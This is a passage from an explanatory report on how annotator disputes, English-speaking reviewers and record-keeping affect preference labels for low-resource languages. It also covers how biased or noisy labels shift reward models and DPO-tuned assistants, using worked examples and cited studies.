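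Another argument for an outside reviewer is that they have less at stake in the conflict than these annotators, who may have had strong opinions about it. In a pool of four, three people may belong to the same side. The moderators in the Tigray study complained that majority votes let the larger ethnic group win whether or not it was right.

English-speaking reviewers may also find it harder to see what a dispute is about. Ali (2026), in *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions*, gives the example of *woyane*. The word means "revolutionary" in Tigrinya, but Eritreans and other Ethiopians may use it for the Tigray People's Liberation Front, a political party. During the war, the government's allies used the Amharic equivalent to imply that all Tigrayans belonged to that party. A reviewer who sees only the translation "revolutionary" can't tell whether a post attacks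 the party or Tigrayans in general.

A single reviewer is also likely to be more consistent than several annotators, which can make mistakes easier to correct. A developer who discovers that the reviewer always marked greetings down can find those labels and reverse them, if the vendor has kept the original votes and a record of each decision. But the reviewer is consistent only in judging the English translations. Software might translate the same greeting as "I hope you are well" in one pair and "Peace" in another, and the reviewer might then treat the pairs differently.

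These arguments are strongest when the dispute is about a fact, a calculation or the purpose of a rule. Annotators could label each dispute by type, and the vendor could send only disputes of these types to the reviewer. In the earlier example, the reviewer would decide the 337 pairs where nothing important is lost in English, and the majority would decide the other 225. If the annotators sorted the pairs correctly, accuracy would be 87.8%, higher than with either the majority or the reviewer alone.

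### Other ways to settle a dispute

The next table compares several methods for 1,000 pairs, starting from three independent votes per pair, each right 75% of the time. It counts only the judgements made after those votes.

| How the project settles a 2–1 split | Extra judgements | Pairs with a label | Labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the three votes | 0 | 1,000 | 84.4% |
| English-speaking reviewer with the bias described above | 562 | 1,000 | 75.4% |
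| Reviewer for facts and rules, majority for the rest | 337 | 1,000 | 87.8% |
| A fourth annotator decides alone | 562 | 1,000 | 84.4% |
| A fourth vote, with ties left unresolved | 562 | 789 | 93.6% |
| A fourth vote, and a fifth if there is a tie | 773 | 1,000 | 89.6% |
| Anyone who is right on 85% of the splits | 562 | 1,000 | 90.0% |

#### Another native speaker

Letting one more ordinary annotator decide alone doesn't improve accuracy on average, because that person is right 75% of the time, the same as the majority they replace. The vendor gains more by adding their vote to the other three. If the fourth vote makes the score 3–1, the larger side is right 90% of the time.

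A fifth vote on the remaining ties gives the same labels as collecting five votes on every pair. It takes 773 extra votes instead of 2,000, because the vendor doesn't pay for votes that cannot change the result.

The invented project has only four annotators, so it would need to find a fifth. Lien and Vishwanath suggest that Facebook use its existing survey feature to ask randomly chosen users who speak the language about disputed posts. A developer could ask an assistant's users in the same way, provided the pair contains nothing private. Ideally, the fifth voter would come from outside the annotators' circle.

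#### Discussion among annotators

In the Tigray study, *The Role of Expertise in Effectively Moderating Harmful Social Media Content*, Ali and his colleagues tested discussion among people who knew the languages well. Seven journalists, activists and former moderators labelled 340 posts over four months, using rules based on those of X (formerly Twitter). When they disagreed about a post, they recorded why and discussed it before deciding on the final label.

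The experts disagreed on 71% of posts at first and on 40% after five meetings. They settled the final labels in discussion, so the 40% is probably how often they disagreed about later posts before discussing them. If so, they learned something from the meetings that they could apply to new posts. For example, they learned of the different meanings of *woyane* when they discussed why they had labelled the same post differently.

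Majority voting would have produced a different label from discussion in 51% of cases. The study had no independent answers to compare the labels with, so this does not show that discussion was right. One persuasive person may have convinced the others. The experts also chose among several kinds of harm, which leaves more room for labels to change than choosing between two responses.

In at least one case, discussion could bring out a fact that most annotators did not know. Some annotators did not flag a post that read "Clean the cockroaches" in translation. One had been in Tigray during the communications blackout and did not recognise the phrase. Another, who lived abroad and had spent the war archiving hateful posts, knew that the government and its allies used it for Tigrayans. A majority vote would give their two labels equal weight. This case is an exception to the concern that speakers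 abroad lose touch with current usage.

Discussing every dispute would take about 140 hours of annotator time if three annotators spent five minutes on each of 562 pairs. A vendor could instead have them discuss 50 pairs early in the project and turn what they learn into examples for the guidelines. Each person should write down their reason before the meeting so that the most senior person does not settle the matter by speaking first.

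#### A speaker and a policy specialist together

In a joint decision, the native speaker explains how each response would sound to the person receiving it, and the policy specialist explains what the rule is for. In the goat dispute, they might agree within a minute that greetings to an older neighbour are not filler. They could then apply the same decision to similar pairs.

The Oversight Board did something close to this with the Burmese post. It worked from translations, as an English-speaking reviewer would, but it ordered two of them and asked the translators whether the key word was ambiguous. A vendor could copy that step by having one speaker answer a reviewer's questions about all 562 disputed pairs, which would take only about 19 hours at two minutes per pair.

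The speaker needs some say in the decision as well as a chance to explain. Facebook had local organisations it called trusted partners. In WNYC Studios' *Ethiopian NGOs Say Facebook Ignored Warnings About Hate Speech*, Tekendra Parmar describes them as "the experts in the room" on how coded language was developing, but some of them said Facebook did not listen. A reviewer who can overrule the speaker without giving a reason may still choose the English reading. Requiring both people to agree, and leaving the pair unresolved if they don't, would prevent this.

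#### Leaving the item unresolved

A vendor can also record that the annotators disagreed. In the invented project, accepting only unanimous votes would give 437 labels, 96% of them correct. Adding a fourth vote on the split items would give 789 labels and 211 ties.

Leaving ties out makes the remaining labels more accurate, but it removes some kinds of message more than others. If speakers are divided about greetings, most of the missing pairs may be requests and apologies. The developer would then have accurate labels for arithmetic but very few for politeness. It is better to deliver the tied pairs with their votes and the reasons for the disagreement, so the developer can see which kinds of message lack agreed labels.

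The contract has to allow the vendor to leave pairs unresolved. If the developer pays only for pairs with a final label, the vendor loses money on each unresolved pair and has an incentive to let someone decide it, even someone who can't read it.

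## Checking a delivered set of labels

The buyer of the invented dataset receives only the letter A for the dispute about the neighbour's goats. To find out how the vendor arrived at it, the buyer or an independent auditor needs the records behind the labels. The buyer should require these records in the contract before work starts, because the vendor may not keep them otherwise.

### Records to require

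| Record | What it lets the buyer find out |
|---|---|
| Every vote, with an anonymous annotator number | How much work each person did, and who tends to vote differently |
| Each annotator's dialect, home region and ability to read English | Whether anyone speaks the variety that users write in |
| Guideline version and language for every vote | Whether the dataset mixes votes cast under different rules |
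| Escalation log, with who decided each pair, why, and which languages they read | How many labels the reviewer chose, and how often against the majority |
| The exact text the reviewer read | Whether the translation lost or changed a meaning |
| Pairs removed before delivery, with their votes and the reason | Which kinds of message are missing |

A buyer can calculate the effective number of annotators from the votes instead of relying on the size of the pool. An annotator's home region doesn't reliably show which dialect they speak. Ousidhoum and colleagues describe researchers who chose people from a region broadly associated with a language variety, although those people did not necessarily speak it.

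The vendor should save the translation the reviewer read along with the name of the software, because an updated version might translate the same message better a year later.

Removed pairs matter because they are rarely a random sample. Suppose a vendor starts with 1,150 pairs and delivers 1,000, and 90 of the 150 removed pairs are requests and apologies. The buyer then gets fewer of the pairs that depend on manners, and an agreement score calculated after the removal will overstate how often annotators agreed.

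### What published standards ask for

Several published guides cover parts of this list. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, provide a template for describing a dataset and the people behind it. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) is a set of questions for teams that use crowdworkers. Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* (2024), a draft for public comment, suggests questions for companies to ask annotation vendors.

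| Guide | Annotator numbers | Guidelines | Disputed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| McMillan-Major and Bender | Number of different annotators | First languages of the people who wrote them, and their proficiency in the language of the data | Separate descriptions of people in different roles |
| *CrowdWorkSheets* | Any combined statistics on the pool | Exact instructions, and how the team checked that they were clear | Patterns of disagreement, and how individual votes relate to final labels |
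| Partnership on AI | Number and location of the vendor's available workers | How the vendor checks that workers understand the task | No question |

Neither *CrowdWorkSheets* nor the vendor guidance covers which language the instructions are in or who settles disputes. The questions in the vendor guidance are about the whole workforce, but a company with thousands of workers may have only four for one language. Its companion document, Partnership on AI's *Transparency Template* (2024), includes a question about how workers can contest rejected work, but the template and the vendor guidance are mainly about working conditions.

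The data statement comes closest to what a buyer needs. A team that filled it in honestly would have to disclose that its guideline writers could not read the language and, if it treated the reviewer as a separate role, that the reviewer could not either. Marivate also wants teams to document power dynamics, which in a labelling project would include who can overrule whom.

The international standard ISO/IEC 5259-4 (2024) includes clauses on labelling specifications, participants' roles, quality checks and the revision of results. Its companion, ISO/IEC 5259-3 (2024), sets requirements for managing data quality but does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics. A buyer therefore can't tell from a vendor's claim to follow 5259-3 how the vendor resolved a split vote.

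Research teams often leave out the details that these guides request. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract information on 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. The papers reported how teams recruited annotators for 90.4% of tasks, but reported the annotators' language proficiency for only 24.0% and their training for 18.7%. Teams released their guidelines for 34.1%. Some may also have taken steps that they did not report. The audit did not record the language of each dataset, so it can't show whether reporting is worse for small languages.

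Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that a checklist introduced in 2022 for papers at major conferences led to a substantial immediate improvement. A commercial buyer has more leverage than a conference because it can withhold payment until the records arrive.

### Protecting annotators' identities

Detailed records can identify people in a small pool. *Text-Only Domain Adaptation for Low-Resource Medical ASR* (2026), a speech-recognition study, lists ten Hausa speakers by anonymous number, with each one's state, region, sex, proficiency and occupation. Eight come from Nigeria's North-East and only one from the North-West, the region that includes Kano, so readers can see whose Hausa is scarce in the recordings. But no two speakers share the same combination of details, and four are the only person from their state, so someone who knew the volunteers could probably work out who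 they were.

Demographic totals can also reveal a lot about a pool of annotators. In *PingPong* (2026), a collection of conversations that switch between languages, all 11 annotators for Indonesian and English were men aged 18 to 24. Totals may also single someone out, since only one of the 11 annotators for Algerian Arabic and French was 55 or older. *VAANI* (2026), an Indian speech project, stores the postal code where each speaker has spent most of their life. This helps with studying dialects, but it could identify someone in a pool of four.

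McMillan-Major and Bender recommend describing annotators at the level of the whole dataset, and using ranges when there are few annotators. But an auditor needs each annotator's details linked to their votes to check whether people from one region vote differently. The vendor could show the linked records to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and give everyone else a summary. Annotators should agree to this arrangement before they start.

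### Removing one annotator at a time

An auditor who has the votes and the escalation log can measure how much the final labels depend on each annotator. The auditor removes one annotator's votes, applies the project's rules to the remaining votes, and counts how many final labels change. The auditor then restores those votes and repeats the test for each of the other annotators.

Under the invented project's escalation rule, deleting a vote from a unanimous pair does not change the label, because the other two votes still match. If the annotators split 2–1, deleting one of the majority's votes leaves a 1–1 split, which the reviewer would still decide. A label can change only when the reviewer sided with the outvoted annotator and that annotator's vote is deleted, because the remaining two votes agree and the pair would not have gone to the reviewer. In the goat dispute, deleting the vote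 for A changes the label to B.

Suppose the annotators split on 270 of the 1,000 pairs, with these results:

| Annotator | Pairs judged | Times outvoted | Labels that change without this annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 750 | 55 | 12 |
| 3 | 750 | 45 | 9 |
| 4 | 750 | 120 | 84 |

The reviewer sided with annotator 4 in 70% of the disputes where the other two annotators disagreed with annotator 4. For each of the other annotators, the figure was about 20%. Annotator 4 and the reviewer probably interpret the guidelines the same way. The auditor should ask someone who reads the language to examine the 84 pairs and note what the disputes were about.

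Annotator 4 may be right. They may be the most careful person in the pool, or the only one from their region. They may also have received more of the difficult pairs, which the auditor can check if the vendor recorded how it assigned them. A reassuring result can also be misleading, because if all four annotators apply the rule against filler in the same way, removing any one of them changes nothing.

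If the project uses a simple majority, the counts have a different meaning, because deleting one of three votes can create a tie but never reverse the label. If annotators are independent and each right 75% of the time, removing one would leave 37.5% of that person's pairs tied, or about 281 of 750. That many ties would be no cause for concern unless one annotator's count were much higher than the others'.

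### Having outside speakers judge escalated pairs again

The auditor can check the reviewer's decisions by asking native speakers from outside the project to judge escalated pairs. These speakers see the two original responses in random order and say which they would rather send or receive. They don't see the earlier votes, the translation or the final label.

Before outside speakers judge the pairs, someone marks the response in each pair that fits the English guidelines more literally, called the English reading, and leaves out pairs where neither response fits better. The auditor then selects 100 pairs whose final label agrees with the English reading and 100 whose label goes against it. Three outside speakers judge each selected pair, and their majority choice counts as the second judgement.

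Suppose the second judgement reverses 40 labels, and 30 of these reversals undo an English reading while 10 introduce one. If reversals were equally likely in both directions, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be the same as getting 30 or more heads, or 30 or more tails, in 40 coin tosses:

2 × P(30 or more heads in 40 tosses) = 0.0022

That is about twice in a thousand, so the labels probably lean towards English.

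The equal groups of 100 are important. If the auditor had instead selected 150 pairs with the English reading and 50 without, outside speakers who disagreed at random with 20% of the labels would also reverse 30 labels in the first group and 10 in the second. If there aren't enough pairs for equal groups, the auditor should compare the percentage reversed in each group.

The original votes can help show where the lean came from. If most of the 30 reversals agree with the annotators' original majority, the reviewer introduced the lean by overruling them. If the original majority had also chosen the English reading, the guidelines or the choice of annotators may be responsible. A pilot with two versions of the guidelines could then test whether the guidelines are the cause.

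The second judgement can also be wrong, since outside speakers may be careless or come from a different generation than the people who will use the assistant. To check for this, the auditor can mix in 50 pairs on which the original annotators were unanimous. If the outside speakers reverse almost as many of these as of the escalated pairs, they may have different tastes from the original annotators, and the reviewer may not be the main cause of the reversals.

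Outside speakers can also be too similar to the original annotators. They may share a dialect with them, or have learned from friends among them that greetings count as filler, so the auditor should ask about both. A large online panel may not solve this problem, because Marivate warns that global volunteer projects can attract too many emigrants and people with good internet access.

A small test can easily miss a real bias toward English readings. With only 10 reversals, at least nine must be in the same direction for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. If three quarters of all reversals really undo English readings, a test with 10 reversals would detect the bias only about a quarter of the time, while a test with 40 would detect it about 90% of the time.

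### Comparing voted and reviewed labels

The auditor can also compare labels settled by vote with labels settled by the reviewer, without recruiting anyone. The two sets should contain similar pairs, for example all requests to an older person, with responses from the same models.

Suppose the auditor finds 60 such pairs with a unanimous vote and 60 that went to the reviewer. The direct response won 24 of the voted pairs (40%) and 42 of the reviewed ones (70%). The margin of error for this 30-point gap is:

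1.96 × √( 0.40 × 0.60 / 60 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 60 ) = 17 points

Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. With only 15 pairs in each group, the margin would be 34 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

The gap still doesn't prove that the reviewer prefers directness. Annotators agreed on one group of pairs and disagreed on the other, so the groups differ in at least one important way. Perhaps the unanimous pairs contained responses so rude that nobody would choose them, while the direct responses in the disputed pairs were milder.

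Comparing the reviewer with the annotators on the same 60 disputed pairs avoids this problem. If the annotators' majority chose the direct response in 27 pairs (45%) and the reviewer chose it in 42, the difference can't come from the selection of pairs. It could still come from annotator mistakes, since the majority is often wrong on disputed pairs.

For later deliveries, the buyer could ask the vendor to split disputed pairs at random. The reviewer would decide half, and more native speakers would decide the rest. Because the two sets of pairs would differ only by chance, a large gap between their labels would show that the method of settling disputes affects the labels.

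### When no outside speakers are available

In the invented project, three of the four annotators judge each pair, so one hasn't seen it. That person could judge the pair if it is escalated, without knowing the earlier votes. This would catch some of the reviewer's mistakes but not those the whole pool shares. The vendor could also ask annotators to judge some of their own pairs again a few weeks later without the guidelines. If they often switched from the blunt message to the polite one, the rule against filler would be a likely cause.

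The buyer should also check that outside speakers are really unavailable. A vendor may have looked only for people who read English, though the work doesn't require it. Someone who can't read at all could listen to both messages and say which one they would send to an older neighbour.

The auditor can test part of the process without any speakers of the language by giving the reviewer 50 old pairs with a new translation and another 50 with the original one. If the reviewer changes 15 decisions in the first group and only 4 in the second, many labels probably depend on the wording of the translation, but the auditor still wouldn't know which decisions were right.

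McMillan-Major and Bender advise dataset creators to state when information is unavailable. A vendor that can't arrange an outside check should mark the reviewer's labels as unchecked and deliver the annotators' original votes with them.

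## What training does with the resulting labels

The developer of the invented project trains a reward model on the 1,000 labels. The training software receives only the prompt, the two responses and the recorded winner. A label that the reviewer reversed therefore counts as much as one on which all three annotators agreed.

### How labels become rewards

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from pairwise comparisons. It gives the chance that a person prefers response B to response A:

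P(B preferred) = σ( r(x, B) − r(x, A) )

Here *x* is the prompt, and r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the rewards, or scores, that the reward model gives the two responses. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and equal rewards give a probability of 50%.

Only the difference between the rewards matters, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. If *p* is the share of people who prefer B, the matching difference is:

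reward gap = ln( p / (1 − p) )

During training, the software adjusts the rewards to make this loss as small as possible on average:

loss = −ln σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points above the rejected one and 2.13 if it scores 2 points below, so training on each label raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's.

### Random flips shrink the gap

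In the dispute about the neighbour's goats, B is the polite message. If speakers prefer the polite message 80% of the time in pairs like this one, the correct reward gap is ln(0.80 / 0.20), or 1.39.

Now suppose careless annotators flip a quarter of the labels at random. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give the formula for what the data then show, where ε is the chance that a label is flipped:

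observed share = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p) = 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65

The reward model still scores the polite message higher, but by ln(0.65 / 0.35), or 0.62, which is less than half what it should be.

More labels make the estimate of the gap more precise but don't bring it closer to 1.39. The estimate would typically fall between 0.21 and 1.03 with 100 labels on such pairs, and between 0.58 and 0.66 with 10,000.

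The shrunken gap may do little harm once the developer tunes the assistant. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out how a reward gap changes the odds that an ideally tuned assistant writes one response and not the other:

new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap / λ)

λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original assistant. If that assistant wrote both kinds of message equally often and λ is 0.2, the correct gap would lead it to write the polite one 99.9% of the time. The shrunken gap would still give 96%.

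### An English reading can reverse the gap

If annotators and reviewers follow the rule against filler, they might flip three quarters of the labels on these pairs, always towards the blunt message. The polite message's observed share is then 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20, or 35%, and the learned gap is −0.62. After the same tuning, the assistant would write the polite message 4% of the time.

With 100 labels, the estimated gap would typically lie between −1.03 and −0.21. With 10,000, it would lie between −0.66 and −0.58, so the extra data would make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

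The learned gap changes sign only if more than half of the labels on a given kind of pair are flipped. In the earlier example, the English-speaking reviewer was right on just 20% of the disputed pairs whose meaning is lost in English. If annotators are right 75% of the time on such pairs, 53% of the final labels are still right, counting the unanimous pairs. The learned gap would be 0.14, compared with 1.69 under a majority vote, so the preference for greetings would nearly disappear but not reverse. The share of correct labels would fall below half only if the annotators also followed the rule.

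Tuning can amplify even a small bias in the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider annotators whose distress at their work makes them favour emotionally validating answers. In one illustration, this raises the share of labels favouring such answers from 50% to 53%, which gives a gap of 0.12. With λ at 0.2, an assistant that initially gave such answers half the time would give them 65% of the time after tuning. These numbers are not measurements, as the paper only proposes a hypothesis and a way to test it.

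Comparisons can also mislead even when every one of them is correct. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking automated policies, describes one policy that scores 1 in 70% of trials and 0 in the rest, and another that averages 0.85. The first wins about 70% of their comparisons despite its lower average. A Bradley-Terry model therefore ranks it first, and more trials increase the statistical confidence in that ranking.

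### Experiments with noisy labels

Reward models tolerate random label errors fairly well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew labels at random from a Bradley-Terry model, which left 33.6% of 300,000 labels different from the noiseless ones. The scaling trend seen with clean labels persisted, with a slightly looser fit. The paper's theory predicts the same trend for noisy labels, but only with more comparisons.

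*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) measures how random label noise affects reward models' scores on RewardBench, a standard test on which guessing scores about 0.5. The average score was 0.804 with 25% of labels corrupted, 0.757 with 50%, 0.722 with 75% and 0.532 with 100%. At 75%, the score had already fallen to 0.548 on the harder chat comparisons but was still 0.872 on the easier ones. Differences in tone may be among the first things a model fails to learn as random noise increases, if they are as subtle as those in the harder comparisons.

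In the same experiments, "systematic shift" had little effect. This was a calibration error in the ratings that did not reverse which response won, so the result does not show that an English reading would also have little effect.

Xu and colleagues tested errors that depend on the item by flipping labels according to features of each pair, such as the length of the responses. They trained models on these labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. Instead, a response's reward is based on how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model was. With 40% of labels flipped, a small model's accuracy on clean data fell from 68% to 52%, barely better than guessing.

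This drop isn't directly comparable with the RewardBench scores because the models and tests differ. But there is clear reason to expect worse results from item-dependent errors, since the model can learn the pattern in the flips.

### What the usual remedies correct

With label smoothing, the developer might set the target probability that the chosen response is better at 90% instead of 100%. This keeps training from endlessly widening the gap between the scores of the two responses in any single pair.

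If the vendor has kept every vote, training can use vote shares instead of majority labels. Two votes out of three for the polite message would then become a target of 67%. Majority labels exaggerate agreement. If 80% of speakers prefer the polite message, most of a random group of three will prefer it 90% of the time, which produces a gap of 2.15 instead of 1.39. Vote shares would average 80% and give the correct gap. *Beyond Binary Preferences* uses a similar method, training on graded labels, but no experiment found so far tests vote shares themselves.

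A noise-aware loss tries to undo the flips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that combines the ordinary loss with the loss for the reversed label, using an assumed flip rate. Over many labels, it has this effect:

corrected share = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

For the random flips above, this gives (0.65 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 80%, which is the true value. The next table shows the results of each method on both examples. The correct gap is 1.39 in both.

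| Method | Learned gap, random flips | Learned gap, English lean |
|---|---|---|
| Single votes or vote shares | 0.62 | −0.62 |
| Majority of three independent votes | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| Label smoothing with a 90% target | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| Correction for 25% random flips | 1.39 | −1.39 |

None of these methods changes the direction of the lean. The correction that perfectly repairs randomly flipped labels more than doubles the lean, because it treats the minority of correct labels as noise.

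The correction would work if the developer used the true flip rate for these pairs. With ε at 75%, the formula turns 35% back into 80%. But the developer can't work out that rate from the labels. If speakers preferred the polite message only 20% of the time and annotators flipped 25% of labels at random, 35% of the labels would also favor it.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that one-sided noise is equivalent to symmetric noise when the two sides are the first and second response, whose order a developer can swap freely. This doesn't solve the problem of labeling errors that depend on whether a message is polite or blunt, because swapping the order doesn't change a message's tone.

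### Methods that look for individual flips

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that most noise-aware methods assume every label is equally likely to be wrong, although people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. Newer methods estimate which labels are wrong.

Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO, estimates a flip rate for each pair from its features. In their tests, it did far better than label smoothing or a fixed-rate correction. The table gives the percentage of clean test pairs on which each model scored the right response higher.

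| Training method | Pythia 1B, no added flips | Pythia 1B, 40% flipped | Llama 3.1 8B, 40% flipped | Mistral 7B, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2 | 51.9 | 65.0 | 62.1 |
| Label smoothing | 67.2 | 53.9 | 65.7 | 63.2 |
| Fixed-rate correction | 70.1 | 47.7 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 70.8 | 78.9 | 78.5 |

These flips were simulated and depended partly on length, which FA-DPO could measure. Polite messages are often longer, so length might help the method find pairs where the preference depends on greetings. It would still need enough correct labels elsewhere to learn that speakers want the greetings. If nearly all the labels on such pairs favour English conventions, FA-DPO has no evidence that they are wrong.

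Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each label a weight from 1 (trust it) through one half (ignore it) to 0 (reverse it). They report that an assistant trained this way kept its win rate with 10% to 30% of labels flipped. But their formula fits the data equally well if every label is reversed and every weight is subtracted from 1. The method therefore starts from an ordinary DPO model and assumes that this model's preferences are right more often than wrong.

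Luo and colleagues also calculate how much a developer can learn from a single label. Suppose the developer knows that 80% of speakers prefer the polite message, and that a given label is equally likely to be intact or flipped. The developer's best guess about whether the label was flipped would still be wrong 20% of the time, because a vote for the blunt message could come from one of the 20% of speakers who really prefer it.

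Real detectors are also imperfect. When 20% of labels were flipped, the method in *PLC-DPO* (2026) assigned those labels an average flip probability of 47%, compared with 20% for the others. For a set of 1,000 labels, these figures imply 252 expected flips, about 158 of them on labels nobody had altered, although some of those labels may have been wrong from the start.

Correcting a bias requires information from outside the labels. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) measured how each training pair affected a reward model's results on a separate test, then reweighted the pairs to reduce the model's reliance on surface features. A developer could try this in a low-resource language with a test set judged by ordinary speakers who had not seen the guidelines. If the test labels came from the same reviewer as the training labels, the reweighting could strengthen the bias.

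### Whether other languages make up for bad labels

A developer might object that 1,000 labels in one small language hardly matter, because an assistant can learn good behaviour from much larger datasets in other languages.

Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) provided early support for this in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*. They started with Aya 23, a model that already handled 23 languages, and trained it on preferences in only some of them. In the languages left out, the model trained on English alone won 46.3% of comparisons with the original model and lost 39.3%, with the rest tied. Spreading the same number of prompts over five languages raised wins to 54.9% and reduced losses to 35.5%.

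Preferences therefore carry over to some extent, but the test prompts deliberately avoided references to particular cultures. The labels came from another reward model, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers. An assistant could do well on this test by being clear and accurate in Turkish, even if it couldn't properly address an older neighbour.

*Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026) trains models to adapt quickly to a new language. The method takes a trial training step in each of several languages, tests the updated model on other preference pairs in the same language, then adjusts the model's starting point so that such steps work better. With only 100 pairs in the target language, it improved win rates over other methods by up to 33.4%.

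The choice of source languages made little difference. Models trained on Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi adapted to French about as well as models trained on Romance languages. This is encouraging for languages with no close relatives among the large ones, although Lin and colleagues mostly simulated scarcity by taking small samples from larger datasets.

Their evaluation could not have detected an English lean. The win rates came from a reward model trained on the full version of the same preference data, so any lean in the labels would also have affected its scores. One of the two datasets, Okapi, began with English prompts. According to Dang and colleagues, its creators translated the responses back into English and had ChatGPT rank them, much as an English-speaking reviewer would.

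When a model learns from fewer labels, each label also has more influence. If 100 pairs are enough to adapt an assistant, an afternoon of labeling by four annotators who share a mistake can teach it that mistake.

### What native speakers' preferences add

In *CARE* (2025), Guo, Naous and colleagues tested whether training on native speakers' preferences improves models' answers to cultural questions. They gathered 3,490 questions, mainly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, on subjects such as social norms and proverbs. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators rated responses from nine models from 1 to 10. The highest- and lowest-rated responses to each question formed a training pair.

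After setting aside 150 test questions per culture, the researchers had 1,513 training questions in Chinese, 644 in Arabic and 757 in Japanese. GPT-4o scored the trained models' answers against human reference answers, and its scores correlated with native annotators' ratings at 0.93. The largest gain was 29%, for Llama 3.1 8B in Chinese. The next table compares the Chinese results with those of models trained on two general-purpose preference datasets of broadly similar size.

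| Preference data | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 6.49 | 3.78 | 3.53 |
| UltraFeedback, translated (1,700 pairs) | 6.38 | 4.16 | 3.31 |
| HelpSteer3 (1,100 pairs) | 6.13 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| CARE (1,513 questions) | 6.90 | 4.89 | 3.61 |

Training on general preferences sometimes made answers to cultural questions worse, which suggests that feedback from elsewhere is not enough. Llama did worse on local questions when trained only on preference pairs about foreign cultures, but did best when trained on a mixture of local and foreign pairs.

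CARE differs from the general datasets in its questions as well as its judges, so the gains may come partly from training on cultural topics. To isolate the effect of native judgement, researchers would need native and non-native labels for the same responses.

Good labels also can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. Llama scored 2.63 on Japanese questions, while a version that other researchers had trained further on Japanese text scored 5.69. Training that version on CARE added only 0.32. For a language with little text, better annotation may therefore achieve less than its cost suggests until the model is better at the language.

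### The missing experiment

None of the studies discussed here shows how the number of annotators, the language of the guidelines or the decisions of an English-speaking reviewer affect a model's behaviour in a low-resource language. Guo and colleagues come closest to linking native speakers' labels to a model's answers, but they did not vary any of these three factors, and they studied Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, which all have plenty of text.

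To test this directly, researchers would collect several sets of labels for the same response pairs, changing one part of the collection process each time. They would train a copy of one model on each set and ask outside speakers of the language to compare the copies' messages. They would need to repeat the training several times, because two runs on identical labels can produce different assistants.

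If a vendor has kept the original votes, the developer can run part of this test without collecting new labels. The developer can train one copy of the model on the reviewer's decisions and another on the annotators' majority votes, then show speakers of the language how each copy would ask a neighbour to mend the fence.
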